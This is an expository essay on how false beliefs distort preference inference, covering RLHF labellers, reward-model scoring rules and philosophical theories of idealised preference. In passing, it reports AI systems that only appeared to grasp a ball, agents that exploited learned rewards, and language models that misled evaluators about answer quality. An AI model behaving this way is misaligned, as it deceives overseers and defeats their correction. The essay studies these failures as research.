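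Some of the decisions came with stated payoffs, such as a bet at two to one. If the model follows the instructions, the observer knows what is at stake, which partly addresses the problem of consistent exaggeration. Capable models mostly behaved consistently across such bets and other ways of posing the same choice. Weaker models could give a probability of 60 percent but refuse a bet that was favourable at that probability. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons, so an answer from one conversation may not describe the belief behind a decision in another.

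Other evidence is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to take on contracts that they might fail to complete. It found their decisions approximately rational given their own estimates of success, assuming only that they preferred more money to less. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "broken links" between observations, beliefs and actions, compares what models report in games with what a simple statistical model can read from their internal activity. One of its measures is whether beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires when new evidence arrives. A model can do well on this and still be wrong if it started from a bad estimate.

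Researchers can question a language model in one conversation and watch it decide in another where it has no memory of the first, but they can't do this with a person. Asking the silent employee how likely humiliation is may make her think about it, and so change what she does at the next meeting. Her answer may also express how afraid she is, as the ratings of people with a fear of spiders may have done.

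A rough answer could still be enough. Suppose the anonymous comments have shown that contributing is worth 2 to her. Her silence then implies that *p* · *L* = 6, so the observer can divide 6 by the probability she states to get *L*, how bad humiliation would be for her. If she says 80 percent but acts on 60, the observer infers that *L* is 7.5 instead of 10 and still concludes that she would be better off speaking. At the true odds, the observer reaches that conclusion for any answer above 6 percent. But if she calmly answers 5 percent and then acts in the meeting on a fearful estimate of 60, the observer infers that *L* is 120 and wrongly advises her to stay quiet.

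## When the people who train AI systems hold false beliefs

The people whose judgements train AI systems can hold false beliefs too. A labeller, someone who judges a system's outputs for its developer, often reads two answers to the same question and picks the one she thinks is better. If she rejects an answer because she wrongly expects it to harm someone, the developer, like the silent employee's colleagues, can't tell from her choice alone whether it came from her values or from a mistake.

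### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers use such choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems trained with RLHF or a variant.

The developer first collects many comparisons and fits a reward model to them. This is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns an answer *y* to a prompt *x* into a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard version, which rests on a 1952 model of choice by Bradley and Terry. It is the softmax rule for two options:

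P(*y*₁ chosen over *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If labellers pick one answer over another 73 percent of the time, the fitted scores differ by 1, and if they pick it 88 percent of the time, the scores differ by 2. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce high-scoring answers.

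A labeller's choice can depend on her beliefs about what the system did, what will follow from it, and what the system can do. Lang and Forré recall a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand had grasped it. A labeller might also reject sound medical advice because she wrongly expects it to make the patient ill, or approve of a robot's shortcut along a cliff edge because she overrates its balance. The formula has no term for any of these beliefs, so their effects end up in *r*.

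### Three ways to score a comparison

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) study labellers' beliefs about what will happen after a partial trajectory, a short record of states and actions such as a few moves in a game. When a labeller compares two partial trajectories, a model of choice gives each one a score and applies the formula above to the difference between the scores. The paper considers the three scores below, where each sum runs over the steps from *t* = 0 to *T* − 1.

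| Score | Formula | What it assumes about the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | She counts only the rewards in the record |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − V\*(*s*ₜ)] | She judges how far each action fell short of the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + V(*s*_T) | She counts the rewards in the record and adds her forecast of what comes next |

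Q\* is the value of taking an action and then behaving optimally, and V\* is the value of behaving optimally from the start. V is the labeller's own forecast, which may be wrong. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised partial return in 2017, and the standard reward model for chatbots amounts to the same score applied to a single step. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed cumulative advantage, though they used its negative and called it regret.

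Marklund and Van Roy compare the scores in a grid where a robot looks for treasure and every step carries a small penalty. Record A shows one step to the left, and record B shows two steps to the right, towards the treasure. With a penalty of 1 per step, the partial return is −1 for A and −2 for B, so partial return predicts that people will prefer A. But most people would prefer B, because it brings the robot closer to the treasure.

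Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot in the second and the treasure in the seventh. The robot needs six more steps after A and three more after B. Two labellers both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly. The first knows these distances, scores A at −1 − 6 = −7 and B at −2 − 3 = −5, and picks B. The second wrongly believes that the edges wrap around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She thinks the robot needs only one more step after A, scores A at −1 − 1 = −2, and picks it.

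An agent that learns through cumulative advantage assumes that the labeller knows the grid as well as it does, so the only way it can explain why a step away from the treasure looked best to her is to place a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy show that the trained agent will keep trying to move left from the leftmost cell, where it stays in place. Standard IRL makes the same mistake with the silent employee.

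With bootstrapped return, the agent can attribute the same choice to a high forecast, V, at the left edge. Once it has seen enough comparisons to separate *r* from V, it discards V and plans with *r* and its own knowledge of the grid, so it goes right.

### When the goal can be recovered

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the labeller's preferences between lotteries over complete, infinitely long futures. The second is that she prefers one record to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it, where she imagines every future using a single rule for the agent's behaviour and a single set of transition probabilities, right or wrong.

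They prove in their alignment theorem that some pair of functions, *r* and V, reproduces all her preferences between records. In any such pair, *r* alone gives her preferences between complete futures, even if V rests on false beliefs.

The second axiom also requires her to expect the same long-run mix of states whatever the record shows, so that an early step has only a passing effect on the future she imagines. The proof uses this because the reward function it constructs equals the true one minus the average reward of that imagined future. Subtracting the average changes no preference if it is the same for every record, but can distort the comparison if it depends on how the record began.

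Many serious fears violate this requirement. A labeller who thinks that one tablet can cause permanent disability imagines a future that depends on that step for the rest of the patient's life. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states to the model can accommodate some preferences that violate the axiom, but their example is a labeller who ignores the future, not one who fears lasting harm.

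They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the walls were solid. The other thought the grid wrapped around, so she placed a high value on every corner. Each compared random pairs of three-step records. The program recovered the same reward function from both, and needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

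That is a lot for 25 squares, and these people chose exactly as the program assumed. Learning also slowed significantly when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one person's forecasts by 2, 4 or 8. An exaggerated fear could slow learning in the same way, because it is a large forecast. One remedy is to show people pairs of records that end in the same state, so that the forecasts cancel and the choice depends only on the rewards in the records.

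### A labeller who fears a safe medicine

Suppose a patient who takes blood pressure tablets asks a chatbot whether she can also take a certain medicine for a headache. One answer recommends the medicine, and the other tells her to wait for the headache to pass. Combining the medicine with the tablets makes 1 percent of patients ill for a week, but a labeller comparing the answers wrongly believes that it makes 60 percent ill. The labeller values relief from the headache at 1 and the illness at −5.

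Suppose she sees, with each answer, how the patient feels an hour later, before any illness could begin. She believes the risk of illness is 60 percent, so she scores the recommendation at 1 − 0.6 × 5 = −2 and waiting at 0, and she picks the recommendation 12 percent of the time. At the true risk of 1 percent, she would score it at 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.95 and pick it 72 percent of the time.

A developer who uses partial return assumes that the whole difference of −2 comes from what is in the record, and concludes that she dislikes seeing a patient take this medicine and feel better. A developer who uses cumulative advantage and knows the true risk looks for values that would make the recommendation worth −2 to someone who also knew that risk. If he keeps the value of a week's illness at −5, he infers that relief is worth −1.95. If he instead keeps the value of relief at 1, he infers that a week's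 illness is worth −300.

From this comparison, a developer who uses bootstrapped return can infer only that relief and the labeller's forecast add up to −2. To separate them, he needs two more comparisons, in which both patients are well a month later.

- One patient took the medicine and her headache went, while the other put up with the headache. The labeller picks the first record 73 percent of the time, so relief is worth 1.
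- One patient was ill for a week and the other was not, and the records are otherwise alike. The labeller picks the first record 0.7 percent of the time, so illness costs 5.

The forecast in the original comparison must therefore be −3.

| Score | What the developer infers | Value of recommending the medicine | What the chatbot learns to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Taking the medicine is bad in itself | −2 | Wait |
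| Cumulative advantage, illness fixed at 5 | Relief is worth −1.95 | −2 | Wait |
| Cumulative advantage, relief fixed at 1 | Illness costs 300 | −2 | Wait |
| Bootstrapped return | Relief is worth 1, illness costs 5, and she expects harm | 0.95 | Take the medicine |

This result depends largely on the extra comparisons. If every pair of records ended in the same state, partial return would give the right values too. But labellers who compare chatbot answers often see only the words, not what happened to the patient. In such data *r* and V always appear as a sum, so no choice of score can separate them. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that their method relies on records that include outcomes as well as actions.

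The method can also fail if the labeller judges decisions instead of outcomes. If she sees a patient who took the medicine and came to no harm, she might say that the advice was reckless and the patient was lucky. She would then be choosing by cumulative advantage, with false beliefs about the risk. Marklund and Van Roy find that none of the three scores recovers a person's goals in this case. Bootstrapped return does work if people choose by partial return, because it can set V to zero everywhere. Experiments are needed to find out which score describes real labellers, and the answer may vary with the task.

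The model also treats the labeller's beliefs as fixed. After reading about fifty patients who took the medicine and stayed well, she may stop fearing it. That would improve her later judgements, but a developer who pooled them with her earlier ones would be fitting one forecast to two different beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are uncertain about the environment and learn about it from the records.

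### When a forecast becomes a goal

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) follow up this work by examining how much harm the usual score, partial return, can do. When labellers compare single steps from the same starting state, their judgements may include their forecasts of what will follow. A developer who fits partial return to enough of these choices then recovers the forecasts, up to a constant, instead of the rewards, so what the labellers value as a means becomes an end in the learned reward.

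They use a small example to show that even a slight confusion can be disastrous. Suppose an agent is in an ordinary state worth 0 per step, and each attempt to leave succeeds 1 time in 100. When an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches a stepping stone worth −1 and can go on to a goal worth 20 before returning to the ordinary state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and yields 19, or about 0.19 per step.

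Now suppose the reward model scores the stepping stone at +1, because labellers like to see the agent on the way to the goal. A full round then earns 21 in 102 steps by the model's scores, or about 0.21 per step. Staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step, so the trained agent never leaves it. Its true reward there is −1 per step, the worst result possible in this environment.

*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), recounts a similar experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on people's comparisons of clips got stuck at the top of the ladder. People had presumably preferred clips in which it climbed, and the fitted reward function made the top of the ladder attractive in itself.

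A false fear can produce the reverse error. If the labeller expects the medicine to cause illness, a chatbot trained on partial return learns that forecast as a penalty for recommending the medicine. The chatbot would still advise patients to put up with their headaches in a hospital that could prevent the illness altogether.

Marklund and colleagues prove their result about slight confusion only for the small example, and they admit that their exact definition of confusion is probably too strict for real systems. They expect trouble where a valuable state is hard to revisit and an unpleasant step towards it is easy to repeat.

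### What the evaluator thinks the system did

Evaluators often see only part of what a system does. In 2024 Leon Lang and colleagues modelled an evaluator who assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced what she saw, then rates the system by the average value of those sequences, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone watching the robot hand thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it has grasped the ball, which she values at 1, and a 10 percent chance that it has not, which she values at 0. She rates the robot 0.9 whether or not it has grasped the ball, so training on her ratings gives it no incentive to grasp the ball rather than only appear to.

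If the developer knew what she believed, he could credit her rating to the grasp she thought she saw. Lang and Forré develop this idea. They doubt that people assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, and assume instead that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security flaw. Let R(ω) be how much she values feature ω. Let λ(ξ, ω) be how strongly the feature is really present in behaviour ξ, and ε(*o*, ω) how strongly she believes it is present when she observes *o*. Then

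her rating of *o* = Σ ε(*o*, ω) · R(ω), and the true value of ξ to her = Σ λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω),

where the sums run over the features. To get from her ratings to the true values, the developer must know which features she cares about, how strongly each is present in every possible behaviour, and how strongly she believes each is present in everything she sees. The only unknown is R. The main theory also assumes that she can give exact numerical ratings, though an appendix deals with choices.

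Even with all this knowledge, the ratings may not determine R. Lang and Forré imagine an evaluator who reads computer programs and cares about security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of the programs has a security flaw that she misses. If she never notices a security flaw in any program, her opinion of such flaws never affects her ratings. A reward function that favours security flaws then fits her ratings as well as the true one does, and a system trained on it could learn to write insecure code.

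The developer can correct for a flaw the rater missed if she has also rated a program whose flaw she noticed. Suppose she rates one program at 1 because she thinks it is valid and has no other relevant features, and another at −4 because she thinks it is valid but has a flaw. Validity is then worth 1 to her and the flaw −5. If the first program has the same flaw and she missed it, the developer can work out that the program is worth −4 to her.

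Lang and Forré prove that a developer can recover the value of every behaviour if each behaviour's true features are a weighted sum of the feature combinations that the evaluator believes she has seen. She may be wrong about many individual cases, as long as her beliefs across all of them are varied enough and the developer knows what they are.

The same calculation works for the labeller who fears the medicine, even if she sees only the words of each answer. She believes with a strength of 1 that the recommendation brings relief and with a strength of 0.6 that it brings illness, and would rate it at −2. Suppose she rates another answer at 1 because she thinks it brings the same relief with no risk. Relief is then worth 1 to her and illness −5, so the recommendation is worth 0.95 at the true risk. But if the developer assumes that she knows the true risk, he infers that illness is worth −300,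 as he did with cumulative advantage.

No developer has a complete list of a person's beliefs, so Lang and Forré ask when a rougher model of those beliefs is good enough. In their terms, a model "covers" the true one if it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. A covering model that leaves no ambiguity still gives the right values. But a broader model allows more explanations, so it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more.

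Assumptions about values can reduce this ambiguity. In one of their examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid to press a button, and the evaluator watches from below, so she cannot tell the upper row from the lower one. The developer can work out what she values from her feedback by assuming that only presses matter to her and that she doesn't care which way round the scene is. Without the second assumption, the developer could not rule out that she likes a press in one arrangement and dislikes its mirror image just as much, because the two would cancel in every rating. The assumption is very plausible, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the developer cannot confirm it from her ratings.

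Lang and Forré propose building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the features people use. They call the proposal preliminary and report no experiments with it. A large model might well represent the idea that a medicine is dangerous, but the developer would still have to find out how strongly a given labeller believes it.

### What the labeller thinks the system can do

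A labeller can understand what a robot did and the terrain it is on, and still misjudge what it will do next. Suppose a short path along a cliff edge is worth 3 if the robot gets across and −10 if it falls, and a longer, safe path is worth 2. A labeller who thinks the robot never slips prefers to see it set off along the edge. A labeller who thinks it falls one time in five values the edge path at 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, so she prefers the safe path.

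Under the cumulative advantage model, the labeller judges each action as if the robot will act perfectly from then on. She may be right that a perfect robot could cross safely near a cliff, but training on her preferences would then lead a clumsy robot to take the same route and fall.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes a model of choice that includes the labeller's beliefs about the agent's abilities. It also bounds how far the trained agent can fall short, based on the gap between those beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs.

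The same paper reports an experiment in which people's beliefs about what an agent could do significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs.

A developer may therefore be able to change labellers' choices by what he tells them about the system. But a statistically significant effect can still be small in ordinary labelling work. Hearing that an agent is unsafe might make labellers expect more accidents, care more about safety, or both, and their choices alone would not show which. Such an effect also does not show how wrong labellers usually are about the systems they judge.

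### Modelling the mistake or correcting it

Much current work on reward models deals with other faults. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* criticises the standard formula for giving a single overconfident score and for rewarding accidental features of the text. A reward model that estimated its uncertainty would help where labellers disagree, but if most of them shared the false fear about the medicine, it would give a wrong score with high confidence. Marklund and colleagues mention systems that separate means from ends only as a future possibility, and warn that even a small remaining confusion between the two could do serious harm.

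A developer can also try to correct the labeller's belief before she chooses. Van Roy describes a proposal in which two AI systems debate which option is better and a person decides after reading the debate. In the medical case, one system could point out that only 1 patient in 100 falls ill, and a labeller who accepted this would pick the recommendation 72 percent of the time instead of 12 percent. The developer would then not need to model her fear.

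This works only if the labeller can tell good evidence from bad. Lang and Forré cite 2024 experiments in which language models led people who were short of time or expertise to think that answers and programs were better than they were. A system that can talk a labeller out of a false fear may also be able to talk her out of a justified one, and her choices afterwards would look the same in both cases.

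## Which preferences count as what a person values

Persuading a labeller that a medicine is safe corrects her only if her new preference is a better guide to what she values than her old one. Economists and philosophers have proposed several standards for judging this. Most replace the preferences a person reveals with those she would have if she knew more and reasoned better, but they differ in how much improvement in knowledge and reasoning they assume.

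### Four accounts of corrected preference

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true preferences. Her manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, including any that rest on factual mistakes, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. As a utilitarian, Harsanyi thought that social policy should satisfy people's true preferences, except antisocial ones such as those based on envy or malice.

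In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure called "cognitive psychotherapy", which a person could at least partly carry out. She repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at suitable moments, while nobody praises, blames or rewards her for what she feels. Brandt considered a desire or aversion rational if it would survive this process, and irrational otherwise. Suppose a woman has hated dogs since one bit her as a child. If repeatedly picturing how dogs usually behave would make her aversion go away, the aversion is irrational.

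In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed person would want for her uninformed self. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want, in this case clear fluids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because knowledge changes what a person needs. Lonnie-Plus would have no use for a phrase book, but he might well want Lonnie to carry one.

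Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts from a simpler mistake. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A and his "volition" is box B. He describes in four ways what would be wrong with simply handing over box A:

- Fred would be disappointed when he opened it.
- He would look back and wish he had chosen box B.
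- What he wanted was the box with the diamond, and he asked for box A only because of his guess.
- If he had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

All four are true of Fred, but only the last two are true of the silent employee with the false belief. She goes home relieved after each meeting and never finds out what she missed, so she feels neither disappointment nor regret. A theory that counted a choice as a mistake only if the person regretted it would overlook mistakes that people never discover because they avoid what would reveal them.

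In Yudkowsky's full proposal, a very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where these extrapolated wishes strongly agreed across humankind.

### Correcting a belief and remaking a person

These accounts differ greatly in how much they change about a person. A minimal correction replaces only her mistaken probabilities, so P changes in the expected-value formula and V stays the same. For the employee with the false belief, this raises the value of speaking from −4 to 1.8. Full idealisation gives her complete knowledge and perfect reasoning, and V may change in the process. After enough reflection, she might stop minding laughter or decide that office meetings are not worth her attention, and we can't use the formula to predict which.

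Yudkowsky uses "distance" to describe how far an extrapolation of a person's preferences is from her present views. An extrapolation is short if she would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and medium if she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. It is long if her present self would find it incomprehensible. Fred, a hunter-gatherer in Yudkowsky's story, moves a short distance when he is told where the diamond is. Working out what he would want an AI's code to look like takes him much further, since he would need years of study and might reject many of his present beliefs on the way.

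Even a minimal correction can require a lot of knowledge. Suppose box B also contains a scorpion, and Fred doesn't know that either. A helper who corrects only his belief about the diamond will get him stung. The helper has to correct every false belief that bears on the choice, and may have to learn a great deal about the boxes first. Fred himself still changes very little, because he wants a diamond and no scorpion throughout.

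The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked the very different roles it can play in a theory of a person's good. One role is finding the best means to what someone already wants, and another seems to be working out what she should want when her wishes conflict. Most objections to idealised preferences apply mainly to the second.

### Whether full information gives one answer

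In 1988 David Velleman objected to Brandt that the same fact can be represented vividly in words, numbers or pictures, and that these may move the same person differently. Suppose the traveller who exaggerates the danger of flying tries cognitive psychotherapy. A crash is easier to picture than millions of uneventful flights, so she could end up more frightened even though everything she imagined was true. If Brandt required her to give the safe flights their due weight, he would have to say how vividly she should picture each one.

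David Sobel raised a related problem in 1994 about comparing whole lives. An idealised adviser would apparently have to experience a life to know what it is like. If she lived several lives in turn, each would affect how she experienced the next. Someone who remembers life in a modern city can't find out what an Amish life is like for a person who has known nothing else. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end. But it is hard to say how she would react to so many memories at once, or why that reaction should settle what is good for her.

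A defender can accept all this and reply that many questions have the same answer under every reasonable procedure. Fred would choose box B whether he read about the diamond, saw a photograph or opened the lid. Yudkowsky calls the scatter of possible answers "spread", and proposes that the AI should leave people's options open where the spread is large. This reply works well for decisions that depend on a few facts, but it helps much less with choosing between two careers or deciding whether to have children, where the spread may be large and the person still has to choose.

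### Whether the informed self speaks for the same person

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that information changes the person who takes it in. Appreciating some experiences requires a particular temperament, and no single personality could appreciate them all. The fully informed adviser might therefore differ so much from the actual person that the person would have no reason to accept her opinions. Sobel added that the adviser might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and think that self better off dead.

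Some economists want to satisfy people's "latent" preferences, the ones they would act on if they were perfectly rational. Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that a person's interests may be quite different from those of her perfectly rational self, so giving her what that self would choose might leave her indifferent or deeply upset her.

Railton's theory offers part of an answer, because the adviser says what she wants for the actual person, given that person's limits and tastes. Lonnie-Plus may have outgrown Lonnie's favourite music and still want Lonnie to hear it. But this works only if the adviser cares about the person she advises. If the theory requires her to want what is good for him, it cannot also define his good as what she wants, so it still has to explain what is good for him.

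In 1996 Rosati proposed instead that what a person would want under improved conditions counts only if her ordinary self would care what she would want under those conditions. Most people would accept the judgement of a version of themselves who had checked the facts and slept well, but many would not accept that of a version who had lived a thousand lives.

Yudkowsky also gives distant selves less authority, but he requires less certainty to act on their warnings than on their positive instructions. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This rule is sensible when waiting does little harm, but a person with an exaggerated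 fear already gets too many warnings. If her distant selves disagreed about whether she should speak in meetings, the rule might keep her silent.

### Who chooses the procedure

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks what makes one procedure for idealising a person better than another. He begins with an imaginary robot that has the instruction "maximize paperclips" written into one part of its program. Engineers could learn what the robot valued by reading this instruction, without idealising the robot, and if they gave it more knowledge, they could check that the instruction stayed the same. People have no such instruction. Their beliefs, habits and wishes are mixed together, and the procedure is supposed to produce the coherent values they lack, so nobody can test it by checking whether it preserved those values.

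Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a computer brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light moving among tiny mirrors, and can say only that the result is a little like happiness. Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies playing in the grass, which the being says would be a terrible mistake. It may have understood something precious that he can't, or it may have become an alien that shares some history with him.

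The same doubt applies to changes people undergo in ordinary life. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who read it would come to approve of the change. Whether egoism is her idealised value then depends on whether the procedure includes reading the book. She can't choose between procedures by asking which one leads to the truth about her values, because on this kind of theory there is no such truth until someone has chosen a procedure.

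Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure for reflection. The first is to specify one that is right for everyone, such as giving each person full information, but information can transform a person, as the novel does. The second is to use the person's present attitudes, but these may not all favour the same procedure. This option also doesn't explain why her opinions about how to reflect should have authority over her other wishes. The third is to use her idealised attitudes, which is circular because she needs a procedure to find out what those attitudes are.

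One reply is to idealise in small steps, with the person approving each before she takes the next. She might begin by sleeping properly and checking a few facts, then let her rested, better-informed self decide how to continue. This makes her less likely to end up with values she finds incomprehensible. Her final values could still depend on where she starts, because different first steps could lead her to approve different second ones. Carlsmith concludes that people can give the judgements of hypothetical selves varying degrees of authority, but that whether to do so is up to them.

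Carlsmith's argument barely affects minimal correction. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot without feelings. If Alfred knew, he would stop caring about it in this way. Carlsmith counts this as a mistake about means, which can be corrected without inventing new values for Alfred. He suspects that idealisation seems attractive partly because people confuse it with correcting such mistakes.

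### Joe in the cafeteria

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a similar criticism of economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. They argue that this approach assumes each person contains an error-free reasoner with coherent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions.

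Infante and colleagues test whether perfect reasoning would reveal a person's hidden preference, using the example of Joe, who is choosing lunch in a cafeteria. Joe takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe but has perfect attention, memory, self-control and reasoning, and all available information. He knows precisely how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. If no calculation settles how to weigh health against enjoyment, he may still feel inclined to take whatever is in front, and Infante and colleagues find no principle of sound reasoning that this would break. Perfect reasoning therefore need not reveal one hidden preference between cake and fruit.

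In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who received a coffee mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but an economist can't determine from facts about mugs which figure is the mistake.

Hausman, who defends purification, replies that Joe may be generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regret his sugar binges. Joe himself can then confirm that he really prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues answer that Joe is also in a context when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, and that in the cafeteria he may think life's small pleasures matter as well. They see no reason to give his judgement at the mirror priority over his judgement in the cafeteria.

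They accept correction in some cases. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, it seems reasonable to assume that customers want to pay less and that an expensive choice is an error. The silent employee's false belief is similar, because there is a fact about how often people laugh. But even when she knows the true odds, her values may depend on context. If contributing is worth 2 to her on a good day and −1 when she is tired, then at the true risk speaking is worth 1.8 or −1.2. Minimal correction removes her error about the risk but doesn't determine which mood reflects her values.

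### Preferences that rest on commitments

In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches looks for Joe's true preference in a commitment he already has, rather than in what a perfectly rational Joe would prefer. Suppose Joe is committed to his health. He cares about it, thinks he has good reasons to, and continues to do so from one situation to the next. He expresses a "values-based preference" when he follows a plan grounded in such a commitment. The procedure is to identify the commitment, find the patterns of eating that fit it, and check whether a particular lunch fits one of those patterns.

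DesRoches compares three ways Joe might approach the cafeteria. If he does what seems best at each moment, he will choose the cake. If he foresees this, he might drink a litre of water beforehand to reduce his craving, which works but is uncomfortable. If he is resolute, he chooses his plan in advance and keeps to it, which gives him the healthy lunch without the discomfort.

The account allows Joe to eat cake sometimes. Suppose he faces 100 lunches. At each one he would like cake this time and fruit at all the others, but he prefers 100 pieces of fruit to 100 slices of cake. If he always acted on the desire of the moment, he would eat cake 100 times, a result he dislikes even while standing at the counter. He can eat cake when his plan allows it, and he can reconsider his commitment altogether. He can also depart from the plan when a desire is so strong that he would be willing to act on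 every desire of that strength. For example, this might let him eat cake at a friend's wedding but not on an ordinary Tuesday.

Joe's plan settles many of the cases in which his choices at the counter conflict. DesRoches concedes that this works only for people who have a relevant commitment. The account also depends on Joe's beliefs, and DesRoches assumes that Joe knows the facts about nutrition. A commitment based on a false belief can also be stable. A man who thinks planes often crash may care deeply about never flying, believe that he has excellent reasons and keep to his plan for forty years. His commitment is stable partly because he never boards a plane and so never learns that he is wrong. An observer should therefore check the beliefs behind a commitment before treating its stability as evidence of what the person values.

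### Fears that survive correction

Some people accept the facts and remain afraid. Whether their fear is an error depends on what exactly has survived.

The employee may state the true risk but still act on the higher risk she feels in the meeting. A minimal correction should then replace the probability she acts on as well as the one she states.

The employee with great dread estimates the odds correctly but rates the harm of humiliation at 300. That rating may partly reflect a forecast of her own feelings. If she expects one burst of laughter to torment her for a year but would get over it by the evening, she is making a factual mistake, and correcting it might lower the rating a lot. But if laughter really would hurt her that much, or if she cares about her dignity for reasons unrelated to how she would feel, she is not making a factual mistake.

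The accounts treat a fear of this stubborn kind differently.

| Account | What it asks about the fear | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Would she have it in the best state of mind for rational choice? | Discount it if strong emotion is clouding her judgement |
| Brandt | Does it survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts? | It is rational |
| Railton | What would her informed self want for someone who has this fear? | Work around it or help her to lose it, whichever is better for her |
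| Yudkowsky | Would she keep it if she were more the person she wishes she were? | It counts only if she would want it to |
| DesRoches | Does acting on it fit the plan that her commitments support? | Resist it, unless it is exceptionally strong |

Brandt's verdict is hard to accept in some cases. A fear might survive because it formed early and is unusually resistant to evidence, and that is a poor reason to call it rational. Harsanyi's verdict excludes too much, because grief and love are also strong emotions, and a person who felt neither would not obviously be a better judge of her own life.

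Fanciullo's analysis suggests one reason to take the fear seriously. He distinguishes genuine desires, which are for things that attract us, from behavioural desires, which we have merely because we are disposed to act in a certain way. A man who loathes the dentist but goes anyway wants to go only in the behavioural sense. What matters to a person depends on her aversions as well as her desires, and someone who is terrified of speaking has a genuine aversion to it. An adviser who ignored her terror because the danger was small would leave out something that matters to her.

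Counting the fear against speaking doesn't always mean giving in to it. Suppose the employee now accepts and acts on the true odds, so speaking is worth 1.8 to her before she counts the terror. The terror subtracts 3 the first time and half as much each time after that.

| Remarks made | Total gain before terror | Total cost of terror | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | −0.9 |
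| 3 | 5.4 | 5.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 5.625 | 1.575 |

Someone who considers one meeting at a time will correctly conclude, at every meeting, that silence is better that day. If she considers a month of meetings, she has good reason to start speaking. But if her terror never faded, she would lose 1.2 with each remark, and staying quiet would be right by her own values. An observer needs to know how her terror would change with practice, and her silence provides no evidence about that.

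A person's own account may not settle whether a motive such as fear belongs to her values, because she can misdescribe why she acts. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but is really acting out of hatred. Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and would be horrified by the decision if his hatred faded, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

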